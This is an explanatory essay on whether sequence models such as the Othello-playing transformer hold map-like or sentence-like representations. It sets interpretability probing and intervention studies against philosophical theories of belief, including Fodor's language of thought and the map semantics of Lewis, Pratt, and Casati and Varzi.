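# Map-like representations in sequence models and the language of thought

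## Beliefs as sentences, beliefs as maps, and how researchers look inside a network

A sequence model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are sequence models, and so are many much smaller networks that researchers build for experiments. Researchers have found that the activity inside such networks carries information about board positions, places and dates, and that altering this activity can change the networks' predictions. These findings bear on an older dispute in the philosophy of mind between philosophers who take beliefs to be sentences in an inner language and those who think beliefs are more like maps.

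In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then recovered the board position from the network's internal activity. If such a network represents the position, does it believe that a given square is occupied, and if so, what form does the belief take?

"Belief" is used here in the broad sense philosophers give it, for the attitude a person has towards anything she takes to be true, including the many things she is not currently thinking about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing,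 hoping or wanting. An Othello player can believe that square e4 holds a black disc, want it to hold one, or suppose that it does to work out what would follow. These are different attitudes to the same proposition, and they lead her to act differently.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this vocabulary to networks. He suggests that a network's currently active attitudes would be found in its temporary activity, and its standing attitudes in its permanent connections. He also counts a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings as a "generalized" propositional attitude, because it can be right or wrong about where things are, even though it has nothing resembling a subject and a predicate. He counts a thermostat's states too. The Othello network easily meets this standard, and Chalmers describes it as having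 attitudes about which discs lie where. But since a thermostat also meets the standard, meeting it shows little about whether the network has beliefs in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't settle whether the network's representations are more like sentences or maps.

### Vehicle, content and format

A representation's content is what it represents as being the case. Its vehicle, as Frances Egan defines the term, is the physical state or structure that carries the content. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) gives the example of a paper map, where the vehicles are the printed shapes and colours and the type of paper is irrelevant. Format is how vehicles are built and processed so as to carry their content.

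Othello begins with four discs on the central squares, including a white one on e4. If Black opens at e3, the white disc is trapped between two black ones and turns black. A scorekeeper might record the result by writing "e4 holds a black disc" in a notebook, or by inking a dot in the right cell of an eight-by-eight grid. A computer might store the same fact in a list of several hundred numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

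The notebook and the grid differ in format, but calling the list of numbers a list of numbers doesn't specify its format. Computers store both sentences and maps as numbers, so researchers can't determine whether a network's beliefs are like sentences or like maps just by observing that its states are numerical patterns. They have to find out how the patterns behave.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose a way to make that precise. On their account, a format consists of two sets of constraints: the values each vehicle can take, and the ways a change in one vehicle restricts the values of others. They compare it to the joints of an action figure. Some figures have legs that move separately, while in cheaper ones moving one leg moves the other too. The scorekeepers' records differ in the same way. Suppose the notebook also contains the line "column e holds three black discs". Changing "black"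 to "white" in the entry for e4 leaves that line unchanged, and it is now false. On the grid, recolouring the dot also changes the number of black discs in the column, because the grid contains no separate record of the number.

Scientists appeal to the format of a representation when its content and vehicle don't explain some behaviour. Female baboons track the ranking of families and the ranking within each family, and they adapt promptly when ranks shift. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's proposal that baboons represent these ranks in something like a tree diagram, where moving one animal automatically changes its relations to all the others. If baboons stored the ranks as sentences, they would need to correct each pair separately. It would also be unclear why animals that can use such a flexible format show so little of that flexibility in other tasks.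 Human mental imagery provoked a similar dispute over whether people who picture a scene use something like an image or something like a description. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this dispute as a classic case.

The comparison with public maps can mislead. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a region of the mammalian brain, that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Their activity matches the arrangement of the spots, since cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another, but their physical arrangement in the brain does not. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani conclude that calling the format map-like is misguided even here. That is too strict if "map-like" means only that relations of any kind among the parts of a representation stand for relations among the things represented. On this looser definition, a map-like representation in a network need not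 be laid out as a miniature eight-by-eight square.

According to the sentence view of belief, whose best-known defender is Jerry Fodor, thinking uses a language of thought, made up of inner sentence-like symbols with parts, grammar and logical operators. On this view, to believe that e4 holds a black disc is to have an inner sentence with that meaning stored where it can be used in reasoning and decisions.

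David Lewis and others defended the map view, on which a thinker has one or more map-like representations of how things are. On this view, a single belief, such as the belief that e4 holds a black disc, is an abstraction from such a representation, much as a reader can take one fact from a map that shows many.

Besides sentences and maps, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the structure of neural networks as a possible third candidate, and says it would perhaps be surprising if human thought matched any familiar technology exactly. Representations in artificial networks may not be exactly like sentences or maps either.

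### Inside a sequence model

Most current sequence models are transformers, which process their input in a stack of layers. The Othello network of Li and colleagues is a small transformer with eight layers. Its vocabulary has sixty items, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The four central squares, including e4, are full from the start, so they never occur as moves. Any information the network may have about the colour of the disc on e4 must therefore come from the effects of moves made elsewhere.

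The network first replaces each move in the game so far with a list of 512 numbers. Every layer then revises the lists in two steps. A component called attention brings in information from earlier moves, and a component called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. Each component adds its result to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys the field, and leaving out some rescaling, the list h after layer ℓ is

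h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + (output of attention) + (output of the perceptron).

The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called the activation there. After the eighth layer, the network turns the activation at the latest position into a score for each of the sixty moves.

Training compares those scores with the move that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern each step, so that the actual move would have scored a little higher. Li and colleagues trained their network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received no rules and no picture of a board, and nothing in its input marked which squares are neighbours or which player had moved. After training, the weights stay the same but the activations are new for every sequence, so researchers look for the current state of e4 in the activations.

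### Probes and what they can show

A probe is a model, much smaller than the network under study, that researchers train to read a chosen fact from the network's activations. To build one for e4, they run many partial games through the trained network and save the activation at some layer each time. They label each activation with the true state of e4 (black, white or empty), which an ordinary program can work out from the moves. Li and colleagues trained their probes on four fifths of their labeled activations and tested them on the rest.

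The simplest probe is linear. It computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the largest sum. A non-linear probe adds a layer of intermediate units between the numbers and the sums, which lets it respond to combinations. For instance, it can respond to one number being high only when another is low.

That extra power can make a probe's score misleading. The list of moves completely determines the board, so even if the activations contained only a compressed copy of the list, a sufficiently powerful non-linear probe could learn to reconstruct the moves and work out the colour of e4. It would score well even though the probe, rather than the network, had worked out the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, gives this as her reason for having doubted the first Othello results, which relied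 on non-linear probes. She notes that a linear probe is too weak to do this.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly assigned label. ELMo's activations cannot encode these labels, which Hewitt and Liang invented afterwards, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a non-linear probe with one intermediate layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The non-linear probe's high control score shows that it can memorise arbitrary labels well, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Li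 and colleagues instead trained their probes on a copy of their network with random weights, where a probe's success cannot come from anything the network learned.

Linear probes can miss information that a network encodes. Barez and colleagues cite substantial evidence that networks encode some things in ways that no weighted sum captures, so a linear probe that fails shows only that the fact is not linearly readable at that point in the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) includes this limit among the accepted lessons of the method. Some researchers have argued for the most powerful probe available. Belinkov (2021), who reviews the debate in *Probing Classifiers*, explains their reasoning that a stronger probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present. This is sound if the goal is to measure the amount of information, but a weak probe that succeeds is better evidence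 that the network itself has computed the state of e4.

Even perfect probes reveal little about whether a network stores its beliefs as a map or as sentences. Researchers can use sixty-four probes, one for each square, to reconstruct the complete board, and the reconstruction is certainly a map. But the researchers chose the squares and put the answers in their places, and they could just as well have written the same answers as sentences.

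### From reading activations to changing them

A network can also contain information that it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy ran controlled tests in which a network did not need a certain property for its task, yet probes could still recover that property with high accuracy. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024), compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

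According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream theories set three conditions for an activation to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Probes test only whether an activation carries information. To test whether it influences behaviour, researchers intervene by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes in the way expected if the representation had changed.

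Li and colleagues proceeded as follows. They took the activation x at the latest move, together with a probe that read some square as, say, white. They wrote down the board they wanted the probe to report instead, identical except that this one square was black, and measured the probe's error L against that target. Then they moved x a short way in the direction that reduces the error,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

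where α sets the size of the step, and let the network carry on computing. Because later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the old board, they repeated the change at each layer up to the last. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the network's predictions come to fit the altered board, the activations that the probe was reading do play a part in producing them. Arguably such a result bears on misrepresentation as well, since the network now acts on a board that differs from the one the moves produced.

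In other experiments, researchers remove the information about a property or add a fixed list of numbers to the activation. Barez and colleagues point out that with all these methods, a change may disturb several features at once, or produce the expected output by a route the network does not normally take. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence of causal influence but much weaker evidence about the mechanism. Chalmers observes that theories of mental content usually appeal to the information a state carries, how a system uses it, or both. Probes and interventions complement each other well because probes roughly measure the information and interventions roughly measure its use.

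### Whether belief depends on inner structure

How much this matters to belief depends on what belief is. Representationalists hold that, in central cases, a believer has an inner representation with the content of the belief, and most add that this representation must play the right part in reasoning and action. For them, whether a network has beliefs depends mainly on what it represents internally. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true, whatever internal mechanism produces that disposition.

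The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, though nobody knows what he is made of. It seems natural to credit him with the belief that a field goal is worth three points before anyone has looked inside his head. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett likewise attribute beliefs on the basis of observable behaviour. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine has beliefs if attributing them is a simple and fairly accurate way to predict its play. Someone who agrees with him could ask, without training a probe, whether the Othello network has beliefs about e4. The difficulty would be that the network does very little, since it only scores the next move.

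Representationalists disagree about which inner structures are enough for belief. Fred Dretske required an integrated set of states that have the function of tracking the world, come partly from learning and are available to guide behaviour. He regarded how rich the set must be as a question of terminology. Chalmers says that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought. Whether the network has beliefs depends on the format of its representations only for those who hold that beliefs must have a particular format. A philosopher who ties belief to inner sentences could accept every result about Othello and still deny that the network believes anything about e4, on the ground that nobody has found a sentence in it.

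## What a language of thought requires

The modern debate over whether thinking uses inner sentences began with Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension already assumed that the mind computes with sentence-like symbols, so anyone who accepted the theories had reason to believe the symbols exist. Philosophers call this inner language Mentalese, which is distinct from English and every other spoken language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a computer's machine language.

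### Sentences in the belief box

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor built a theory of belief on these symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this theory, a person believes that p if and only if she has a symbol in her "belief box" that means that p. The box is a metaphor, taken from Stephen Schiffer, for the role a symbol plays, not a place in the brain. A symbol is in the box if it functions as a belief, serving as a premise in reasoning and combining with desires to produce action. An Othello player who believes that e4 holds a black disc may have the same symbol in her belief box that a player who only wants e4 to hold one has in her desire box.

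A map could also meet the requirements described so far. The language of thought hypothesis adds that the symbols have parts, and that a symbol's meaning depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. Almost everyone agrees that the content of a belief can be complex, but Fodor claimed that the believer's state is complex too. If a player believes that e4 is black and d4 is white, her inner sentence contains, as a part, the same symbol she would have if she believed only that e4 is black.

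This structure is supposed to explain how a physical system can reason. To get from "P and Q" to "P", the system needs one mechanical operation that detaches the left-hand part of a conjunction. The operation works on any conjunction because it responds to the symbol's form, not its meaning. A machine with well-chosen operations of this kind will derive true conclusions from true premises. Fodor also argued that such structure explains why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Some philosophers object that if form determines every step, meaning plays no role. They hold that mental computation can be sensitive to meaning as well, a view that is compatible with structured symbols.

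Daniel Dennett raised an objection in a review of Fodor's 1975 book. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark predicted the program's play well, yet nothing in the program had that meaning. Fodor answered by distinguishing the representations a system uses from the rules by which it handles them. The chess program explicitly represents positions on the board, but it never uses a rule about getting its queen out early, so it doesn't need a symbol for that rule. Fodor required an explicit symbol only where a belief is acting as a cause. By this standard, the Othello network could conform to the rule that every move must capture a disc without having any state that represents the rule. But if its predictions depend on e4 being black, a follower of Fodor should expect some state in the network to mean that e4 is black.

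Fodor said much less about what puts a symbol in the belief box. In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz discusses a condition that Fodor and Ernie Lepore tentatively suggested, that symbols count as beliefs and desires if they interact to cause the actions that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. He imagines a prehuman ancestor who gets cheese for pressing a button whenever two colour chips differ. She sees a red chip and a green one, and presses. On one trial, a malfunction replaces her inner sentence "the colours differ" with "the colours are the same", and "pressing when they differ brings cheese" with "pressing when they are the same brings cheese". The errors cancel out, so she presses as before, and her experience and all her dispositions are unchanged. On the suggested condition, she now believes that red and green look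 the same, which Pautz finds absurd. He argues that stricter conditions fail too, and that belief depends on what is accessible at the level of the whole person. Fodor's defenders can accept that the ancestor has this odd belief, but the case shows that finding a symbol with the right meaning in a brain or a network would not settle whether it is a belief.

### Six properties of a sentence-like format

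Earlier defenders often equated the language of thought with the view that mental representations have structure. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) think this is too weak a requirement, because pictures and maps have structure too. They list six properties that make a format language-like: discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate-argument structure, logical operators, inferential promiscuity and abstract conceptual content.

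A representation has discrete constituents if separate parts of it stand for an individual and for each of its features. Deleting "square" from "That is a pink square object" leaves the other words in place. A picture of a pink square has no such parts, since the patch that shows the colour also shows the shape. Having several representations isn't enough, because the parts must combine into a whole and stay distinct within it. In *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science* (2023), a reply to commentators, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that someone can have one mental map of Brooklyn and another of St. Louis without either being a constituent of anything. Similarly, finding that one probe can read whether e3 is occupied and another can read the colour of the disc would be weak evidence that the Othello network has discrete constituents. Better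 evidence would be an intervention that erased the colour while the network went on treating e3 as occupied.

Role-filler independence concerns how the parts combine. The role of agent is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and John is the same constituent whether he does the loving or receives it. An unordered set containing John, Mary and loving would have discrete constituents but no roles. Maps have the property only partly, because moving a marker on a map also changes its position relative to everything else. Some neural networks combine a role and a filler by multiplication. If the role is a list of numbers r and the filler a list f, their tensor product is a grid whose entry in row i and column j is

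r<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>j</sub>.

A later step can recover the filler from the grid, so the network can simulate sentence structure. But neither list is part of the grid, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues conclude that such a network lacks role-filler independence. A network with role-filler independence would use the same pattern for the agent, whoever that was, and the same pattern for John in any role. If only the roles were exchanged, the network should then continue a story about John loving Mary as if Mary loved John.

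In predicate-argument structure, a predicate applies to an argument and the result is true or false, as in "Mary is tall". Pictures and maps can be accurate or inaccurate, but they often, and perhaps always, lack this structure. A language of thought requires the structure to be in the vehicle, meaning the representation itself, and not only in its content. Even a very simple neural network can represent that John smokes with a single node that is active when he does. The node's content has a subject and a predicate, but the node itself has no parts. Similarly, a single lantern can mean that the British are approaching the shore.

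When a probe classifies e4 as black, the subject and predicate come from the researcher's label. The probe could be just as accurate if the network had an unstructured state for each colour on each square. To find predication, researchers would have to find a component for "black" that is the same from square to square, and show that detaching it from e4 and attaching it to c5 changes the network's moves as expected.

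Logical operators are symbols such as "not", "and", "or" and "if". They too must be independent of what they combine with, so that "not" is the same symbol whatever sentence it negates. A thinker who infers "B" from "A or B" and "not A" uses the operators "or" and "not". A picture of a park without rabbits represents their absence, but it has no operator because it doesn't negate anything. For the same reason, a state that stands for an empty square in Othello wouldn't count as negation. A network with a "not" would have a component that reversed the effect of any content researchers combined it with, whatever the subject.

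The fifth property, inferential promiscuity, means that representations are available for inference, automatically and without help from a spoken language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who thinks that the coffee has run out, and that she should stop at the shop when it does, and so comes to think that she should stop at the shop. By contrast, the state of a smoke detector carries the information that there is smoke, but it can only set off the alarm. The Othello network allows little testing of this property because it uses the board only to score the next move. In a language model, researchers could look for a stored fact that combines with many others to yield conclusions on different subjects.

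Abstract conceptual content leaves out sensory detail. A symbol can stand for bottles without specifying a shape or colour, while a picture of a bottle has to show some shape. According to one influential theory, the early visual system has separate "feature maps" that record where particular colours and shapes occur, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite these as a clear case of representations without abstract content. To find abstract content in a network that handles text and images, one would look for a pattern that occurs for the word "bottle" and for photographs of very different bottles, and that affects the output in the same way each time.

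### A cluster, with other formats beside it

Many of the six properties, perhaps all, are not necessary for a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat them as a cluster, like the typical features of a species, so finding one makes it more likely that the others are present. But a system can have some of the properties without the rest. A mind might apply "or" to two whole maps, for instance, and so have a logical operator without any predicates. Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022), in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, suggest that there are many languages of thought, in different species and in different systems of one mind. Human vision may have predicates but no logical operators.

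Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that some thought uses mental images, mental maps or several other formats rather than a language. Fodor also allowed for mental images alongside inner sentences. So a map in a network or a brain is not evidence against the language of thought as its current defenders understand it, though it would count against the stronger view that beliefs are always sentences.

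The philosophers Adina Roskies and Colin Allen objected that this makes the hypothesis nearly vacuous, since even feature maps would qualify. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that feature maps don't appear to have any of the six properties. That is a fair answer about feature maps, but it doesn't help with a system that has two or three of the properties, which is a real possibility for networks. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also admit that they don't know whether the six properties are what makes something a language of thought or only symptoms of a deeper mechanism, though their working assumption is that the properties are symptoms. If so, a network could have all six and still not be the same kind of system as a mind that thinks in sentences.

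### Learning what a "wudsy" is

Much of the case for a language of thought rests on experiments with people. In one that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues discuss, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) asked participants to work out the logically complex meanings of made-up words from examples. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is either blue or green. The researchers then built computer models of the learner, each with a different set of basic symbols, and compared the models' answers with the participants'.

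Models that had no logical connectives did worst, whether they relied on simple features, on similarity to earlier examples or on a bias towards one answer. Models that built every connective out of a single one, such as "not both", did better. Models with separate symbols for "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if" did better still, and adding words like "every" and "some", which range over objects, improved the fit again. Adding symbols that range over properties didn't help, so more expressive power doesn't by itself improve the fit.

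The comparison between "not both" and the full set of connectives is the most informative. "Not both" is enough to define all the other connectives, so the two kinds of model can express the same concepts, but their definitions differ in length. In models of this family, a concept is usually easier to learn when the basic symbols allow a short definition of it. The result is therefore evidence about which symbols are basic for people, as well as about what people can grasp.

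The psychologist Gary Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, accepts that logical operators explain these data well but doubts that they underlie everyday thinking. The participants were adults, and the shapes and colours were easy to name. In other experiments, people's success with even the simplest rules depended heavily on how easily they could name the features. Children under about five have great trouble learning categories defined by simple logical rules, and adults are known to find "either A or B but not both" hard. The adults' difficulty is a problem for the models that fitted best, because "not" and "if and only if" are enough to define this rule in a few symbols, as the negation of "A if and only if B". Lupyan adds that Piantadosi himself later argued that "and" and "or" could be learned.

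Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't insist that the operators are innate, so the point about learning barely weakens their position. They reply to the point about errors that people often reason badly because of how the mind stores and uses beliefs, not because of the beliefs' format. This may be true, but if success is evidence for logical operators and failure is always attributed to something else, the errors can't count against the hypothesis. The defence would be stronger with an independent reason for the failures.

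One test of whether young children think with a symbol for "or" uses three cups. One sticker is hidden in a single cup, and another is hidden in one of a pair of cups. A child who wants a sticker should choose the single cup, yet children as old as three do so only about half the time. The psychologist Susan Carey thinks this is because they imagine one possible outcome at a time instead of using a symbol for "or". Alderete and Xu (2023) gave three-year-olds an easier choice between two transparent gumball machines, one that might deliver the gumball they wanted and one that was certain to. About 90% chose the certain one. The result suggests that the cups task overloads children's memory, though it doesn't show that the children who succeed are using "or".

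Another group of commentators, led by Thomas Griffiths, objected to using the models as evidence. A neural network without inner sentences can be trained to have the same learning biases as a model that has them, so a good fit to human answers doesn't show what format human thought takes. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree, and say they cite the models mainly to show that symbolic approaches are still productive. Their evidence about format comes more from experiments that test the representations directly.

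### Object files

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' most detailed example of this kind is the object file, a representation the visual system uses to follow an object and store information about it. In a typical tracking experiment, people watch many moving items and keep track of a few that the experimenter has marked. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that object files are short mental sentences, with one part that picks out the object ("that") and others that describe it ("is red").

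People can keep tracking an object while its colour or shape changes, and even after forgetting those features, so the part of the representation that picks out the object doesn't depend on the parts that describe it. The descriptions don't depend on one another either. People forget an item's colour and orientation separately, and they can remember whether a book was open after forgetting its colour. They also attach features to the wrong object, and may remember a number seen on one item as belonging to another that passed close by. Some of these effects persist when participants have to repeat words aloud, which makes it hard for them to describe the items to themselves.

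Object files also seem to have abstract content. If people briefly see a picture of an apple on a moving object, they are quicker to respond to the word "apple" on that same object than on a different one. The effect doesn't extend to words that are merely associated, such as "bread" and "butter". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know of no research that has looked for logical operators in object files.

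Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery objected that misplaced features are too easy to find to be good evidence of role-filler independence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues replied by distinguishing mistakes in perception from mistakes in memory, a distinction that researchers who study networks could also use. Someone who glances at a blue square and a red circle may see a red square and a blue circle. That mistake could happen while the visual system is still combining features, even if the resulting representation is a single picture-like whole. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues rely on mistakes that people make after they have stored the objects correctly. If a stored colour can move to another object without the other features, it must still be a separate part of the stored representation. The experiments could have turned out differently. Vision scientists originally thought that memory stored each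 object as a unit, in which case people would have forgotten its features together.

Lupyan remains unconvinced and points out that researchers have good reason to treat visual representations as picture-like. Ned Block takes a middle position, holding that perception is picture-like but that visual working memory, which holds what people have just seen, has a more language-like format. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues disagree with Block about perception but could accept his view without giving up much, since it still allows for language-like representations of objects in the mind. On either view, the memory experiments are better evidence for separable parts than the word-learning models are, because the experiments test what happens to the parts.

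### Whether human thought meets the standard

Lupyan worries more generally that human thought may not have the six properties to the degree that the hypothesis requires. When he and Lilia Rissman gave people a nonverbal task of sorting scenes by who was acting and who was acted upon, about 40% failed to discover the rule in the time allowed. The rest applied it more readily to typical agents than to unusual ones. People can miss a rule without lacking the role of agent, so the 40% figure is weak evidence that they lack it. The preference for typical agents is harder to explain if the role is the same whoever fills it. Lupyan also asks why critics who say that neural networks only simulate the combining of parts assume that people do more. If people only approximate sentence structure, a network that does the same is no further from a language of thought than they are.

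In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers is willing to accept structured representations but rejects Fodor's further claim that thinking is computation on symbols. In a neural network, the basic operations apply to individual numbers that have no meaning of their own. Chalmers says that composing and decomposing sentence-like patterns would be only "a tiny subset of the operations" that such a system can perform on them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that combining representations is itself a computation, however the system carries it out. The two positions are compatible for a transformer, whose layers could put together and take apart larger patterns by doing arithmetic on single numbers. To support Fodor's stronger claim, researchers would have to show that later layers respond to the structure of those patterns in the same way whatever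 the patterns are about.

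## What a map is, and what it cannot say

The idea that beliefs are maps comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In his 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*, he called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". According to *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, he meant beliefs that someone holds consciously and expresses in words or images. He set aside habits, such as an animal's avoidance of food it has learned is harmful.

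Ramsey put only some beliefs on the map. On his account, someone who accepts a law of nature has a rule for judging: "if I meet an F I shall regard it as a G". An Othello player's belief that e4 holds a black disc would be on her map, but her belief that a trapped disc always changes colour would be more like a rule for redrawing it.

In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), D. M. Armstrong built a similar division into a theory of belief. He held that beliefs about particular facts are structures in the mind that map reality. The elements of the map get their meaning from the believer's capacities to act selectively towards things of the relevant sort. General beliefs are dispositions to extend the map according to a rule, in the same sense that brittleness is a disposition. Armstrong counted beliefs in logic and pure mathematics as general beliefs, so they aren't on the map either. His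 map does include the belief that something of a certain kind exists.

The best-known test of the contrast between maps and sentences comes from Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* (1994). Lewis asks whether someone could take a piece of paper that represents, among much else, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne), and tear off a scrap that represents only that. This might be possible if the paper is full of writing, because one of the sentences could be "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy". But any scrap of a map that shows this will also show that the suburbs are adjacent, that a street runs along their border, and something about their size and shape.

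Lewis concluded that if mental representation is map-like, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps. This affects how beliefs explain actions. If someone walks east from Fitzroy because she believes that Collingwood lies that way, Fodor can say that one inner sentence helped to cause the walk. On the map view, the cause is her whole system of beliefs, which represents Collingwood as east of Fitzroy, among other things. Lewis didn't claim to know which view is correct, and argued that the everyday understanding of belief leaves the question open.

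David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed the map view further in *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996). Blumson, in *Mental Maps* (2012), quotes their remark that there are "many jigsaw puzzles you might make out of the map", none of which has a claim to contain the basic pieces. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also argued that maps can explain people's ability to think indefinitely many things, which Fodor had used as evidence for inner sentences.

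On this view, a thinker may have several maps. The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2024), in a chapter on belief, recalls the street directory that Melbourne drivers used to keep in their cars. It was excellent for driving but useless for hiking because it left out many trails and nearly all the topography. He suggests that people similarly change the map that guides them when they face a different question.

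Psychologists arrived at the idea of mental maps by studying how animals find their way. Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948, based on experiments with rats in mazes. Researchers now apply it to people, chimpanzees, birds and bees, as Camp notes in *Thinking with Maps* (2007). Some of the evidence comes from the brain. Besides the place cells in the hippocampus, *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality* (1994) describes cells in a neighbouring region that signal which way the animal is facing, wherever it is. It also describes evidence that information about the animal's speed is available there.

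In 2009 the philosopher Michael Rescorla used robots to argue that navigation needs no inner sentences. A robot can assign probabilities to different maps and revise those probabilities as it moves, apparently without logical connectives, quantifiers or predicates. Blumson replies that the probabilities explain the robot's success, and that the robot could assign them to sentences instead. It is also unclear whether animals need maps to navigate. In *Navigating image space* (2025), Glennerster considers whether they might rely on a representation based on images. So an animal's ability to find its way is fairly weak evidence about the format of its thoughts.

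### A semantics for nine squares

Philosophers have tried to work out what maps can represent by looking for rules that specify when a map is true. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp (2018) examines the two most developed proposals, one by Ian Pratt (1993) and one by Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi (1999). The nine squares below illustrate how they differ. They come from the middle of an Othello board just after Black has opened at e3, with B for a black disc and W for a white one.

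| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | B | |
| **4** | B | B | |
| **5** | W | B | |

In Pratt's semantics, a marker's type and its position have separate meanings. A function I gives what each type of marker stands for, so B stands for black discs. A function μ takes each position on the map to a place in the world. If (x, y) is the cell in column x from the left and row y from the top, then μ(2, 2) is the square e4. Each marker on the map is a pair of a type and a position, and

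⟨X, (x, y)⟩ is true if and only if I(X) is at μ(x, y).

The marker in the middle is ⟨B, (2, 2)⟩, which is true because a black disc is on e4. The map contains five such pairs, all true. If the mapmaker had forgotten that Black's move turned over the disc on e4, the middle marker would be a W. That one false pair would make the whole map false, even though the other four would still be true.

Pratt also requires that the map as a whole leave out nothing of the kinds it marks. Suppose someone rubs out the W in the bottom left corner. The four remaining pairs are still true, but the map is now false because it doesn't show the white disc on d5.

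Casati and Varzi's semantics starts with coloured regions, treating each region of the map like a name and each colour like a predicate. All the regions of one colour together form an atomic map stage. A stage is true if the places it covers have the property that the colour stands for and all the other places on the map lack it. The whole map is true if all its stages are. If the cells marked B and W were coloured black and white, the map would have two stages. The black one would be true because d4, e3, e4 and e5 hold black discs and the other five squares don't.

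The smallest unit that can be true or false is therefore much larger than in Pratt's semantics. One misplaced black cell makes the entire black stage false. Camp objects that people can judge part of a coloured area correct without considering the rest.

The two proposals can also differ on whether a map is true. Blumson points out that in Casati and Varzi's semantics a blank map is true whatever the world is like, since it has no stages that could be false. Similarly, removing the only white cell from the Othello map removes the white stage, and the remaining map is true because d5 doesn't hold a black disc. In Pratt's semantics this map is false, provided that his condition covers markers the mapmaker could have used but didn't.

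### Whether a blank spot means that nothing is there

Both proposals reflect the common intuition that if a map doesn't mark something at a place, it isn't there. Rescorla takes this intuition as evidence that maps don't contain predicates. "Snow is white" is true if snow is white, whatever colour other things are. But in Casati and Varzi's semantics, a grey area standing for mountains is true only if there are mountains in that area and none in the rest of the mapped region. Rescorla argues that if grey were a predicate, we would have to drop the second requirement. A map with two grey patches and a gap between them would then be true even if the mountains continued through the gap, which seems wrong to him.

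Blumson is willing to accept that the map would be true. He thinks the gap only suggests there are no mountains there, just as remarks in conversation often suggest more than they state. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal and one says Portugal is too mountainous, the other can infer that Spain isn't. The reader of a map can similarly assume that a cooperative mapmaker would have coloured the gap grey if it were mountainous.

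Rescorla had anticipated this reply with a case in which the mapmaker cuts the gap out with scissors. The cut map no longer suggests anything about that area, although without the second requirement it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the intact map. Blumson answers that the intact map still represents the area in the gap, so its reader can expect the mapmaker to have marked any mountains there. He compares this to saying "Portugal is too mountainous and Australia is Australia", which may suggest that Australia isn't too mountainous even though the second half adds no information.

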